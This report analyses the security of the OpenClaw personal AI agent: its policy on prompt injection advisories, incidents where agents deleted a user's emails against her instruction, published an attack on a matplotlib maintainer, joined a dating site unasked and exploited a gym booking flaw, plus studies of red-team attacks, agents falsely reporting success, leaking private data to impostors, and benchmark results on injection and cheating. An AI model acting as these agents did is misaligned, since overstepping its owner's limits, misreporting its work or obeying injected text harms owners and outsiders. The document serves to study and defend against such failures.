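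The project has a good reason not to count every successful prompt injection as a vulnerability. An advisory normally tells users which update to install, and no update can reliably stop prompt injection. Counting every case would fill the list with reports that nobody could close, and maintainers, who were receiving about twelve reports a day, might overlook flaws they could fix.

Critics reply that the user suffers the harm either way. A manipulated model doesn't have to bypass the tool policy if the policy already allows what the attacker wants. Under the rule, OpenClaw's most permissive configuration can also be the most dangerous and still have the fewest vulnerabilities. With approvals and the sandbox off, as they are by default, a hostile instruction that deletes the owner's files crosses no boundary, so it doesn't count as a vulnerability. A way around an allowlist does count, but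 only if the operator has turned the allowlist on.

OpenClaw has fixed some of the flaws that allowed prompt injection. For instance, a folder's name could insert instructions into the system prompt, so the project began removing certain control characters from the name. *Dangerous by default* calls this a shortcut and argues that the folder's path should be passed as data, outside the prompt. The criticism is fair, because a filter for known bad characters can miss instructions written in other ways. However, the proposed alternative works only if the model never needs to read the path.

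The project's rule is sensible for deciding what needs a patch, but users can't judge their safety well from it. OpenClaw could keep the rule and also publish a record of successful injections, with the settings that allowed them and those that would have prevented them. Outsiders could then see how much harm falls outside the advisories. At present, they mostly have to trust the project's judgment on the 746 reports it closed.

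### Did open code help?

Open code made flaws easier to find, since companies could look for them without the project's permission. Within a couple of weeks, AISLE, a company that uses AI to look for vulnerabilities, found the flaws behind 15 of the first 73 published advisories and proposed fixes. depthfirst's AI system found the January flaw by following the token through several source files, each of which looked harmless by itself.

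Repairs have often been quick too. OpenClaw fixed the January flaw before its finder described it publicly, and it fixed the Claw Chain flaws about three weeks before Cyera described them. Steinberger credits openness for this speed. He is probably partly right, but the project also had unusual help, including engineers from NVIDIA, full-time maintainers from Tencent and security software from OpenAI. A small open-source agent project can receive the same kind of AI-generated reports but have no one to handle them.

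OpenClaw's developers also keep adding code that needs checking. By August 26, 2026, GitHub listed more than 80,000 commits, or recorded changes, which is nearly 300 a day since the project began. Some of the security work has made the software less convenient. Steinberger says the developers tightened allowlists knowing that some features would stop working for people with a single machine, although much of the danger was to installations with several users.

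Flaws in open and closed agents can't be compared well, because outsiders can't inspect the harness of a consumer agent such as Muse, and its maker can repair a flaw on its own servers without publishing an advisory. Counting advisories would make the more secretive product look safer. The company does have a real advantage in being able to update every user at once. A self-hosted OpenClaw gateway remains vulnerable until its owner installs the update, and the published fix shows attackers where the old code was weak.

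## What goes wrong when nobody attacks the agent?

An agent can do harm even if its software has no flaws and nobody has sent it a hostile message. It may follow an instruction that was too vague or lose track of a clear one. The damage then depends on what it can access and change, because a mistaken plan to delete old mail is harmless if the agent can't delete anything.

### Orders that leave too much open

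People leave much of an instruction unstated because another person would fill it in. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenClaw agent that was told to check its email and respond when appropriate. It answered the same emails repeatedly, since nothing in the instruction ruled out a second reply. The researchers took several days to get this short instruction right. They first told the agent to devise its own way of tracking its replies, and finally limited it to unread messages.

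In the same study, a person asked another agent to keep a timestamp in a file up to date and watch whether it became stale. The agent started two background programs with no condition for ending and reported that the setup was complete. When the person asked what would happen with ten such files, the agent correctly listed problems such as wasted resources, but it left both programs running and offered to build a larger version.

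In both cases the agent roughly followed its instructions, which didn't include a stopping point. A human assistant would have supplied one without thinking about it.

### An instruction lost in a large inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected her OpenClaw agent to her main inbox. She asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to posts quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The agent began deleting emails anyway. Yue sent commands to stop from her phone, but they had no effect. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* describes screenshots of those commands. She ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and ended its processes.

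Yue believed that the size of her inbox had triggered compaction and that the summary had dropped her instruction. This fits how compaction works, but she was not certain it was the whole cause. She had earlier tried to remove every line telling the agent to be proactive from its instruction files, and thought she might have missed one.

It is also unclear how much was lost. Windows Central reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* records only that it reportedly tried to delete them. At a conference the following week, the researcher Kate Crawford spoke of an "entire inbox", which seems unlikely because Yue stopped the agent partway.

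The agent had worked well on a small test inbox for weeks, so Yue had some reason to trust it. But a small inbox may never trigger compaction. Suppose the model's context window holds 200,000 tokens and an average email takes 500. Under OpenClaw's current rule, compaction would start at 150,000 tokens, or about 300 emails. If the agent reads a test inbox of 50 emails in a new session each day, compaction never starts, and even a hundred perfect runs would not test whether the instruction survives it. A read-only connection to the real inbox would have been a better test.

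A read-only connection would also have been enough, because Yue wanted only suggestions. With a read-only token, the mail service would have rejected every deletion, regardless of what happened to her instruction.

Afterwards the agent apologised and told Yue it had saved a "hard rule" in its memory to show her a plan and get her approval before acting. This rule was also only text in the prompt, so Yue would have been relying on the same kind of protection as before.

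### The article about a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, running on OpenClaw, proposed a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's volunteer maintainers, closed the proposal because the task was open only to human contributors, PC Gamer reported.

The agent then published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of gatekeeping and linked to it under the closed proposal, with the comment "Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." Shambaugh said the agent had tried to bully its way into the software by attacking his reputation. According to Willison (2026), the agent later published an apology but kept submitting code to other projects and blogging about it.

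Nobody has established how much of this the agent did on its own. Willison thought it looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do by itself, but noted that an owner could easily have prompted it to write the article. The operator later came forward anonymously. Longterm Wiki, which keeps a copy of Shambaugh's account, reports that the operator called the agent a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to open-source scientific software. The operator had not explained why they kept it running for six days after the article appeared.

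The operator had followed common security advice by running the agent in a sandboxed virtual machine and giving it its own accounts. These two measures protected the operator's personal data but not Shambaugh, because the agent published the article through an account it was supposed to use. The operator had also switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. This may be good for privacy, but it made problems harder for any provider to notice.

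A rule in the harness requiring approval before publication would have stopped the article if the operator didn't want it. No control on the operator's own machine would have helped if they did, because they could have approved the draft or turned the control off.

The affair led to another failure that involved no attacker. The news site Ars Technica published quotations attributed to Shambaugh that he had never written, and later admitted that AI had fabricated them. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh guesses that the reporters used a chatbot, and that it made up plausible quotations because it couldn't open his blog, which blocks AI scrapers.

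### A dating profile and a place in the queue

Jack Luo, a computer science student, set up an OpenClaw agent to explore its abilities and connect to platforms for agents, such as Moltbook. He later found that it had created a profile for him on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site where agents act for their owners, and was screening possible matches. Luo told reporters in February 2026 that he had not explicitly told the agent to do this and that the profile didn't represent him authentically.

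Luo's account is the main evidence, and it leaves open what the agent read before it joined the site. The configuration he described still makes the result fairly easy to understand, because joining a dating site for agents fits a broad instruction to explore agent platforms. Luo was presumably thinking about what the agent could do, not how it might present him to strangers. A list of approved websites would have helped, because the agent would have had to ask before contacting MoltMatch for the first time. Luo would probably have refused based on the name alone.

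The evidence for the gym case is much thinner. ClawBeat's *Security leaders must prepare for likely threats, not sensationalized agentic attacks* (2026), an AI-generated summary of an article in the security magazine CSO, describes an OpenClaw agent that was given the simple task of making a booking and used a flaw in the gym's booking system to manipulate the appointment queue, presumably in its user's favour. The summary does not identify the owner or describe the agent's settings, so we don't know whether the user had urged it to get a place by any means.

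If the account is right, the other customers lost out. A sandbox that allowed connections to the gym would have made no difference, and an approval prompt might have shown the user only an obscure web request. The harness could instead have offered a booking tool with fixed fields for the class and the time, and no other way of contacting the gym's server. The most reliable remedy was for the gym to fix its system, since a person could have used the same flaw. An agent makes this more likely because it can try unusual requests regardless of whether they are allowed.

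### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* is the most detailed study of what OpenClaw agents do when several people give them orders. Shapira and colleagues ran six agents for two weeks in February 2026 and invited twenty AI researchers to use them or try to break them. Many of the researchers attacked the agents, but mostly with ordinary requests in plain English, some of which an honest colleague might have made.

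Four agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) used the model Kimi K2.5, and the other two (Doug and Mira) used Claude Opus 4.6. Each ran on its own rented virtual machine and could use email and the chat service Discord. The researchers gave the agents unrestricted shell access, in some cases with administrator rights, and let them edit their own instruction files.

The agents obeyed most requests from people other than their owners when the requests didn't look harmful. The agents Doug and Mira listed, created and transferred files for a researcher who had no authority over them. After another researcher complained about a lost message and claimed to be short of time, Ash gave him a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine. Jarvis refused a direct request for a social security number contained in an email, but revealed it when the same person asked for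 the whole message.

Shapira and colleagues attribute such failures partly to the agents' lack of a "stakeholder model", a reliable representation of whom the agent serves and what it owes to everyone else. They found that the agents tended to satisfy whoever was speaking most urgently, recently or forcefully.

When a researcher changed his Discord display name to that of Ash's owner, Ash detected that the user ID was different and refused his requests. The same trick worked in a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation. Ash then overwrote its own memory and instruction files and gave the impostor administrative access. Several researchers had failed to impersonate the owner before one found this gap.

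In the best-known case, a researcher asked Ash to keep a fictional password secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it proposed resetting its mail program instead, and the researcher approved this twice. Ash reset the program and reported that the secret was gone. But the email was still on the provider's server, and the owner had to set the mail program up again. The study's website describes this as the destruction of a mail server, but the corrected paper makes clear that Ash removed only its local email setup.

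Other failures had less to do with disobeying the owner:

- Ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each were enough to put a mail server out of action, and the agent did not warn its owner. A larger mailbox would have lasted longer.
- Quinn's answers broke off with an "unknown error" when researchers asked about politically sensitive subjects, such as the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai. The researchers attribute this to the model's Chinese provider.
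- Ash published the names of six researchers without their consent. One of them then used its apologies to extract larger and larger concessions, until it agreed to leave the server. It stayed as soon as its owner told it to.
- Two agents told to respond to each other's messages continued for about an hour before ending the exchange themselves. The first version of the paper had put this at nine days or more.

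On the study's website, Shapira counts ten vulnerabilities and six cases of safe behaviour. Ash rejected more than 14 prompt injection attempts, including instructions hidden in an image. It also refused to forge an email's sender, even when the researcher presented this as a harmless exercise. Doug warned Mira that the same person had made a suspicious request to both, and the two agents agreed to be more careful.

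These cases show that the failures can happen, but not how often. The participants were looking for weaknesses, and Shapira and colleagues did not document every attempt that failed. Newer models would probably handle some of the requests better.

### How much of the study survives Steinberger's reply?

In a post on OpenClaw's blog, Steinberger objects that the researchers ran the agents with administrator rights, disabled guardrails, broad shell access and no sandboxing, and presented the results as what ordinary users get. He adds that OpenClaw is meant for one trusted person per agent. In the corrected paper, Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they loosened the default settings and did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, and they call their setup a "homebrewed" system for several agents and users.

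Two parts of the reply are weaker. Each agent ran in an isolated virtual machine, which protects personal files better than the ordinary installation on a laptop. OpenClaw's own sandbox was off, but that is the default. The study's shell access was looser than the February default, but in early April OpenClaw began running commands without asking by default. Steinberger's post cites figures from April 30, so by the time he wrote it, new users were getting much the same shell access as in the study, though without the administrator rights.

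| Finding | Does it apply to an ordinary single-user agent? |
|---|---|
| Agents obeyed people who were not the owner | Mostly not in direct chats, where the default pairing rule keeps strangers out. It does apply if the owner lets other people in |
| An impostor used the owner's display name | Not if the gateway admits only the owner's permanent account number |
| Agents reported success when the task had failed | Yes, because this doesn't depend on who gives the order |
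| Agents started programs that never end | Yes, because the current default lets them run shell commands freely |
| Large attachments filled the mail server | Yes, if the mailbox is small, because anyone can send an email |
| The provider cut off politically sensitive answers | Yes, if the owner uses the same provider and it still does this |

Steinberger is right that the study's most alarming incidents came from a setup his project advises against. They are still relevant to families and small teams, who may well share one agent without reading the security guide. For someone who uses an agent alone, the false reports of success matter most. If an agent says it deleted a private email but didn't, its owner has no reason to check, and a sandbox or a stricter list of senders wouldn't reveal the mistake. The owner needs a separate check, such as ordinary software that searches the mailbox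 for the email.

### Stopping, slowing and undoing

A stop command should work from every channel the owner uses, and the harness should execute it without going through the model. Otherwise, the agent handles it like any other message. OpenClaw's queue settings can make a new message wait until the current turn ends, which might explain why Yue's stop command had no effect, although she did not establish this. During the dispute over the published names, Ash announced "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times but still replied whenever someone new addressed it, because it had no way to mute itself.

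The command also has to reach everything the agent has started, including background programs, sub-agents and scheduled jobs. Owners can test this by giving the agent a long, harmless task and trying to stop it from their phone. As a backup, they can revoke the agent's access on the mail provider's website, which works even if the gateway isn't responding.

Stopping an agent is only useful if somebody notices the problem in time. A rate limit gives the owner longer to do so. If the harness allows *r* deletions a minute and the owner needs *t* minutes to notice and stop the agent, the number of deleted messages is at most

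*N* = *r* × *t*.

With a limit of two deletions a minute and a delay of ten minutes, the owner loses no more than 20 messages. An agent that deletes one message a second would get through 600 in the same time. The limited agent could still delete 960 messages during an eight-hour night, so the limit needs a daily cap as well. The limit also slows down legitimate work. Clearing out 10,000 old newsletters would take about three and a half days at that rate, even without the cap.

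Reversible deletion, such as moving email to the bin, which `gmail.modify` allows, limits the harm without slowing the agent. The owner still has to notice the mistake before the service empties the bin. Outgoing messages are harder to reverse, but the harness can hold each one for ten minutes so the owner can cancel it.

For messages to strangers and public posts, a draft that waits for approval is safer than a delay, because nothing is sent if the owner is asleep. The harness must enforce the wait by blocking the send tool until the owner agrees. A prompt telling the agent to write only drafts can disappear, as Yue's instruction did. According to Steinberger, people who use GPT models with OpenClaw can also run them through OpenAI's Codex harness, whose Guardian feature checks individual actions. This interrupts them less than approving each request by hand.

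The table compares these controls with the four cases, assuming in the matplotlib case that the operator did not ask for the article.

| Control | Yue's email | Matplotlib article | Dating profile | Gym booking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop command executed by the harness | Saves the remaining messages | Too late for the article, but could prevent further posts | Helps once Luo notices | Probably too late |
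| Approval of drafts | Only if it also covers deletions | Prevents it if the operator objects | Prevents it if it covers new profiles | Only if the user understands the request |
| Reversible action | Restores the messages from the bin | The operator can remove the article, but people have read it | Luo can remove the profile, but people have seen it | Depends on the gym |
| Rate limit | Reduces the loss | No effect on a single article | No effect on a single profile | Little or no effect |
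| Fixed rule in code | Prevents it by denying deletion | Prevents it by denying publication | Prevents it by allowing only approved sites | Prevents it by allowing only ordinary bookings |

Fixed rules work best because they apply even when nobody is watching and don't depend on the model's memory. But like least privilege in general, they require the owner to know in advance what the task needs. That was easy for Yue, who wanted only suggestions. Luo wanted to see what his agent could do, and a short list of approved sites would have kept him from seeing much of that. For an experiment like his, approving each new site is probably the better compromise.

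### Who answers for what the agent does?

Yue called her loss a "rookie mistake" and blamed herself, but the case became part of a wider argument about responsibility at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports Crawford's complaint that technology companies avoid responsibility by blaming the algorithm. Crawford wants a full audit of an agent's actions to establish what went wrong and who is responsible. OpenClaw's saved transcripts could supply much of the evidence, but the owner of a self-hosted agent controls them and could delete them or refuse to hand them over.

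Shapira and colleagues ask who was at fault when Ash reset its mail program. They consider the person who requested the reset, the owner who set no access controls, the developers of the harness, the provider of the model and the agent itself, but do not choose among them. They also discuss two legal grounds for holding companies liable. Product liability covers harm from a defective design, while the law of unjust enrichment can make a company give up profits it gained unfairly at other people's expense. Both seem easier to apply to a company that sells an agent than to volunteers who give the code away, and unjust enrichment law achieves little where there are no profits.

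The owner seems the natural person to hold responsible first for harm to outsiders, because owners choose the accounts and permissions and can switch the agent off. The developers' share is larger if a control they provided, such as a stop command, fails. But this doesn't help an injured person who can't find the owner. Shambaugh had to appeal publicly for MJ Rathbun's operator to contact him, and the operator came forward anonymously. Shapira and colleagues cite proposals for identifiers that would link each agent to a responsible person. With such an identifier, Shambaugh or GitHub could have contacted the operator during the six days the agent kept running.

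## How do the agents and their safeguards perform in tests?

Incidents show how an agent can fail, but estimating how often requires controlled tests, in which researchers give an agent a fixed set of attacks or tasks and count the results. Either the model or the harness can stop an attack. The model can refuse or detect an injected instruction, and the harness can block a call, require a person's approval or isolate the command. Users can replace a weak model by changing a setting, but once a model has followed an attacker's instructions, only the harness can still protect them.

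Newer models have since replaced the ones tested in the early 2026 studies, so the success rates are out of date. They still help to show where the protection came from.

### OpenClaw with and without an approval layer

*Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (Shan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw's development branch with six models in March 2026. The researchers ran 47 harmful scenarios of up to three turns each and counted how many the system blocked, first with OpenClaw's own permission system and then with an extra approval layer they had built. This layer let known safe commands through, checked the others for risky patterns, and required a person's approval for anything of medium risk or above.

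| Model | Blocked without the layer | Blocked with the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 of 47 (83%) | 43 (91%) |
| Qwen3 Max | 32 (68%) | 34 (72%) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 23 (49%) | 31 (66%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 13 (28%) | 15 (32%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 (23%) | 12 (26%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8 (17%) | 9 (19%) |

Changing the model shifted results by up to 66 percentage points, while adding the layer shifted them by at most 17. Across all six models, the layer stopped only 18 of the 156 attacks that got through without it. It checked each tool call separately, so it could miss an attack split into harmless-looking steps. Its patterns also missed some encoded commands.

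Even this modest improvement may be overstated, because no real approvers took part. In the Anthropic experiment that Willison described, most people approved a clearly dangerous command. Shan and colleagues also didn't measure how often their layer would interrupt harmless work.

The "sandbox" in Shan and colleagues' tests was just a designated folder, and the researchers logged attempts to leave it without preventing them. The agents blocked only 17 percent of these attempts, the most alarming figure in the study. This shows that most models will open a file elsewhere on the disk, but not that agents can break out of a container, which Shan and colleagues recommend using.

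In many of the scenarios, the agent received a direct request for something harmful, which OpenClaw's pairing rule would stop a stranger from sending. In one scenario that a stranger could attempt, the agent had to summarise a file containing a hidden instruction to send out private data. Claude and Qwen refused, GPT's behaviour varied, and the other three models followed the instruction even with the approval layer on.

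### Risky orders at thirteen stages of an attack

Wang, Gao and colleagues gave 205 risky instructions to OpenClaw and five products based on it (*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, April 2026). The instructions covered 13 stages of an attack, from exploring a network to stealing data and destroying files. An attack counted as successful if the agent carried out the instruction. Overall success rates ranged from 16 percent for MaxClaw to 55 percent for QClaw, with OpenClaw at 19 percent. The products used different models, so these rates don't isolate the effect of the harness.

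With GPT-5.4 mini, OpenClaw carried out 71 percent of the instructions to gather information about a target, but none of those to send stolen data out. The first figure is less worrying than it looks because many of the information-gathering instructions involved commands that administrators use every day, such as listing network connections. An agent that refused them all would be of little use to administrators.

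Wang, Gao and colleagues also tested OpenClaw and KimiClaw with the same model, Kimi K2.5.

| Stage | Success in OpenClaw | Success in KimiClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Moving to other computers on the network | 8% | 67% |
| Obtaining tools for an attack | 14% | 57% |
| Reading credentials | 29% | 14% |
| Sending data out | 20% | 0% |

The researchers attribute KimiClaw's weakness in the first two stages to its harness, which continues further through multi-step tasks. KimiClaw did better in the last two, perhaps partly because its web interface rejects messages that mention certain sensitive files. These percentages are based on few cases. The 8 and 67 percent in the first row, for example, fit one and eight successes in 12 cases. Still, a harness can evidently be safer at one stage and more dangerous at another, and an overall score doesn't show this.

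### Rewriting an attack until it works

Tests of OpenClaw by Zhang and colleagues indicate how much the wording of an attack matters. They first gave the agent ten malicious skills as published. With each of three models, it followed the harmful instructions in only one of the ten. They then used VeriGrey, a program they had built to rewrite malicious skills. With up to 20 runs per skill, it found working versions of at least eight of the ten on each model.

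The models and the harness stayed the same, so the attacks succeeded more often because of the rewriting and the repeated attempts. Testing only the original skills would have made OpenClaw appear to resist 90 percent of malicious skills, even though most of the ones it resisted were clumsy.

In one run, the agent recognised that a skill was probably an attack but still ran the attacker's command. The rewritten skill included a statement that no manual intervention was necessary. An approval rule in the harness could still have stopped the command if the user had refused to approve it.

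Zhang and colleagues picked the ten skills from 74 that scanners had flagged, choosing those whose harmful behaviour would be visible in the agent's record. The ten are therefore not a representative sample of ClawHub.

### Changing only the model or only the harness

*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) provides the best comparison of models and harnesses. It tested seven harnesses at their official default settings, with up to four models each. A program generated the 330 cases and their imitation files and websites. It measured success by the resulting state, such as whether a file had changed, not by what the agent reported.

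The table covers the 150 cases in which an attacker uses an email, web page or other outside material to plant a lasting instruction in the agent's own files or get it to install a malicious skill. An agent can complete the user's task and fall for the attack in the same run, so the two percentages can add up to more than 100.

| Harness | Model | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
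| OpenClaw | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 83% |
| OpenClaw | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% | 76% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.4 | 65% | 76% |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 79% |
| NemoClaw | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 76% |
| Nanobot | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 73% |
| ZeroClaw | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 75% |
| SeClaw | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 50% |

Changing only the model in OpenClaw shifts the success rate by 27 percentage points, while changing only the harness around Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifts it by 56. In the March study, however, the model mattered far more than the added layer. One likely reason is that the March scenarios often asked for something obviously harmful, which developers train models to refuse. Personal agents routinely save notes, so a request to save a bad one gives the model less reason to refuse.

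Some of these numbers are inflated because Li, Hu and colleagues selected attacks that had worked on OpenClaw with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which puts both at a disadvantage. In the final test, 81 percent of the attacks worked on this combination, so about a fifth apparently failed when repeated.

Li, Hu and colleagues conclude that the safer harnesses give up a good deal of usefulness. SeClaw clearly does, since it completed only half of the users' tasks. But with Claude Sonnet 4.5, ZeroClaw completed almost as many tasks as OpenClaw and let through less than a third as many attacks. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, however, 63 percent of attacks on ZeroClaw succeeded, against 20 percent on SeClaw. ZeroClaw's protection seems to depend heavily on having a good model.

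With Claude Sonnet 4.5, NemoClaw did hardly better than OpenClaw, although it runs the agent in a restricted sandbox to protect the rest of the computer. This is probably because the attacks only had to change the agent's own files, which the sandbox must let the agent write to so it can keep notes.

Another 150 cases begin with the bad instruction already in the agent's files and test whether it causes harm during a later task. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the instruction caused harm in 69 percent of cases in OpenClaw and 30 percent in ZeroClaw. This time ZeroClaw was safer but completed fewer of the users' tasks, 64 percent compared with 81 percent for OpenClaw.

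The results also suggest protecting SOUL.md and AGENTS.md first. In OpenClaw, SOUL.md was the easiest file to poison, at 71 percent, and an instruction in AGENTS.md was the most likely to cause harm later, at 78 percent. An operator could make both files read-only without much inconvenience, because they rarely need to change.

The attack success rate depended even more on the test than on the harness. At most 1 percent of attacks from AgentDojo, an older, widely used set of prompt injections, succeeded against GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. More than 60 percent of attacks in the new cases in the table succeeded against the same two models in OpenClaw.

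### What added defences achieve and cost

Zhang and colleagues also used VeriGrey to compare four common defences on part of AgentDojo, with the older model GPT-4.1. They used a strict measure, counting a harmful goal as achieved if the attack worked at least once in up to 100 runs.

| Defence | Harmful goals achieved | Ordinary tasks completed when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 85% |
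| Repeating the user's request after every tool call | 65% | 87% |
| Labels around outside text | 68% | 81% |
| A detector that stops the run | 22% | 50% |
| A list of permitted tools, chosen before the run | 17% | 82% |

The first two defences, which rely on the model to heed them, barely helped. OpenClaw's labels for untrusted content work similarly, though newer models may heed such labels more. Repeating the user's request had worked much better against a simpler attack program, cutting its success rate from 41 to 17 percent.

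The detector stopped most attacks but also caused many ordinary tasks to fail, much as PIGuard did in the tests by Ma and colleagues. The list of permitted tools was the best of the four. A model writes the list from the user's request before it reads any outside text, and the harness then blocks all other tools. The list can't prevent an attack that uses a permitted tool, so it would not help much with a task that legitimately requires reading and sending mail. Adding the list to Google's coding agent Gemini CLI reduced the number of harmful goals VeriGrey achieved from nine out of ten to five, and the agent still produced its code fixes.

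These figures are a fairly trustworthy comparison because Zhang and colleagues built the attack program but none of the four defences. More often, one team builds both the defence and the test, as Shan and colleagues did. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) also built both in *ClawKeeper*. Their defence is a package of three safeguards for OpenClaw: written safety rules, a plugin that checks the agent's actions and settings, and a "watcher". The watcher is a second OpenClaw agent that monitors the first and can make it pause and ask the user.

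ClawKeeper was tested in March 2026 on a clean installation, using the model GLM-5. The case studies used OpenClaw 2026.3.8. The test included 140 attacks, 20 in each of seven categories. Two people reviewed each run and counted a defence as successful if it blocked the threat without disrupting legitimate functions. ClawKeeper succeeded in 85 to 90 percent of cases in every category. Seven existing tools scored between 45 and 70 percent, and none covered more than three categories.

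ClawKeeper stopped 123 of the 140 attacks overall, which is encouraging, but its lead over rivals within a single category is uncertain. It stopped 17 of the 20 attacks that tried to leak credentials and the best rival stopped 14, a gap of three cases that could easily be chance. The test included only attacks, so it doesn't measure how often ClawKeeper would interrupt an ordinary task. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that running the watcher on the user's own machine takes about as much computing as a second OpenClaw. Running it in the cloud avoids this but sends the agent's conversations to another server.

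### Figures for newer models

On October 7, 2026, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Sol was 99.99 percent robust against direct injection and 97.13 percent robust against indirect injection (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The indirect figure matters more for a personal agent because it covers instructions hidden in emails and web pages. With a failure rate of 2.87 percent, some attacks would still succeed over many hostile messages.

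Security companies have published much worse results. In August, *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Simon Segal, 2026) tested eight models as workplace agents in 147 hostile scenarios, and every frontier model failed in most of them. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon.

These results don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's. A success rate depends on the attacks as well as the model, so a company can raise or lower it through its choice of attacks. Companies that sell protection have a reason to look for attacks that work, while a model's developer has a reason to publish a reassuring number.

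The security company Gray Swan also tests models from many developers. In its public prompt injection contest, analysed by Dziemian and colleagues, 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios, and about 3.2 percent of their attempts succeeded. A later contest, in November 2026, drew 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8 percent succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3 percent against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The two contests used different models, tasks and rules, so their similar averages don't show that models have stopped improving. Gray Swan's contests also collect jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its own rules, so the November figure is not a rate for prompt injection alone.

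Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks with no attacker involved, for example by tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary they should respect. The test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one run, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

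GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. A user who picks a model only for its resistance to injection would miss this difference. Gray Swan tested the models in its own environments rather than in OpenClaw, whose settings might have prevented some of the harm.

An agent can also fail to do the job. On November 24, 2026, the OpenClaw Foundation published ShellBench, which it designed with Parsewave, Hugging Face, Red Hat and the University of California, Berkeley. It tests agents on 100 everyday tasks involving emails, calendars, spreadsheets and receipts, with short requests and realistically untidy folders. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* that even agents with the leading models left an average of four out of ten tasks at least partly unfinished.

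The foundation has little reason to exaggerate such failures, which makes the result more credible. If a user delegated five such tasks a day and the results were independent, the agent would fully complete all five on only about one day in 13. Most incomplete tasks are probably harmless, such as a spreadsheet with a missing receipt, but the user still has to find the receipt, which uses up some of the time the agent saved.

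### From a test to months of ordinary use

A perfect score can overstate an agent's safety. All 720 injection attempts failed in the evaluation of Claude Code that Anthropic commissioned. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, explains that these were 72 scenarios run ten times each. If the ten runs of a scenario always turned out the same way, there would be only 72 independent results. The attacks' true success rate could be as high as 4 percent, ten times the limit for 720 independent attempts.

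Neither limit applies to a different kind of attack, which the security researcher Johann Rehberger later used against Claude Code with the same automatic reviewer switched on. It succeeded in roughly 60 to 80 percent of a small number of attempts. Rehberger arranged the material so that the agent's own reasonable next steps led it to run his code, with no harmful instruction for the model to detect.

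Test results also become outdated when the harness changes. Shan et al. and Liu et al. tested OpenClaw in March, before a change to its defaults let it run shell commands without asking. Version 2.0 then changed approvals again and let new installations learn skills automatically. Testing an agent with its default settings, as Li, Hu et al. did, is a sensible way to represent ordinary users, but the results may not apply to the next version's defaults.

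Researchers also disagree on what counts as a successful attack. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that many tests look for evidence in the agent's record that it followed the injected instruction. Its own OpenClaw test instead checks which actions the tools carried out. The two methods can give different results when an agent reports actions it never completed.

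Researchers rarely attack real accounts. Shan and colleagues intercepted outgoing network requests; Li, Hu and colleagues used imitation mail and chat services; and *Conartist* (2026) describes an isolated OpenClaw sandbox for 576 attacks. Real use could be safer or more dangerous than these tests suggest. A real mail service might put a hostile message in the spam folder before the agent could read it, or warn the owner about a suspicious login. But a real mailbox contains years of private messages, and it can be large enough to trigger compaction, as Yue's apparently was.

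Most tests are also short. Shan and colleagues allowed three turns, and Li, Hu and colleagues used a separate container for each case. A personal agent may run for months, accumulating memory, skills and scheduled jobs. *Agents of Chaos* lasted two weeks, but with loosened settings and people who were trying to cause trouble. Akhond and colleagues studied problems that OpenClaw users reported from ordinary use, but people post mostly when something worries them.

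To estimate a user's actual risk from a test result, we would also need to know how many hostile messages an ordinary agent reads in a month. Measuring this would require recording what many people's agents read, including private mail, and few users are likely to agree to that.

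## How do enterprise deployments limit an agent, and how does that compare?

An organisation can limit an agent through systems that neither the agent nor the employee using it controls. An administrator decides which accounts the agent has, a login service issues its tokens, and a gateway outside the agent can check each tool call. By contrast, most of OpenClaw's rules take effect on the machine where the agent runs, and the owner can switch them off.

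Three large cloud companies document such controls in detail. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives agents accounts in a company's directory, and its Agent 365 lets administrators monitor and manage the agents. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers Bedrock AgentCore, and Google Cloud offers the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Customers build many kinds of agent with these products, so the protection depends heavily on what each customer sets up.

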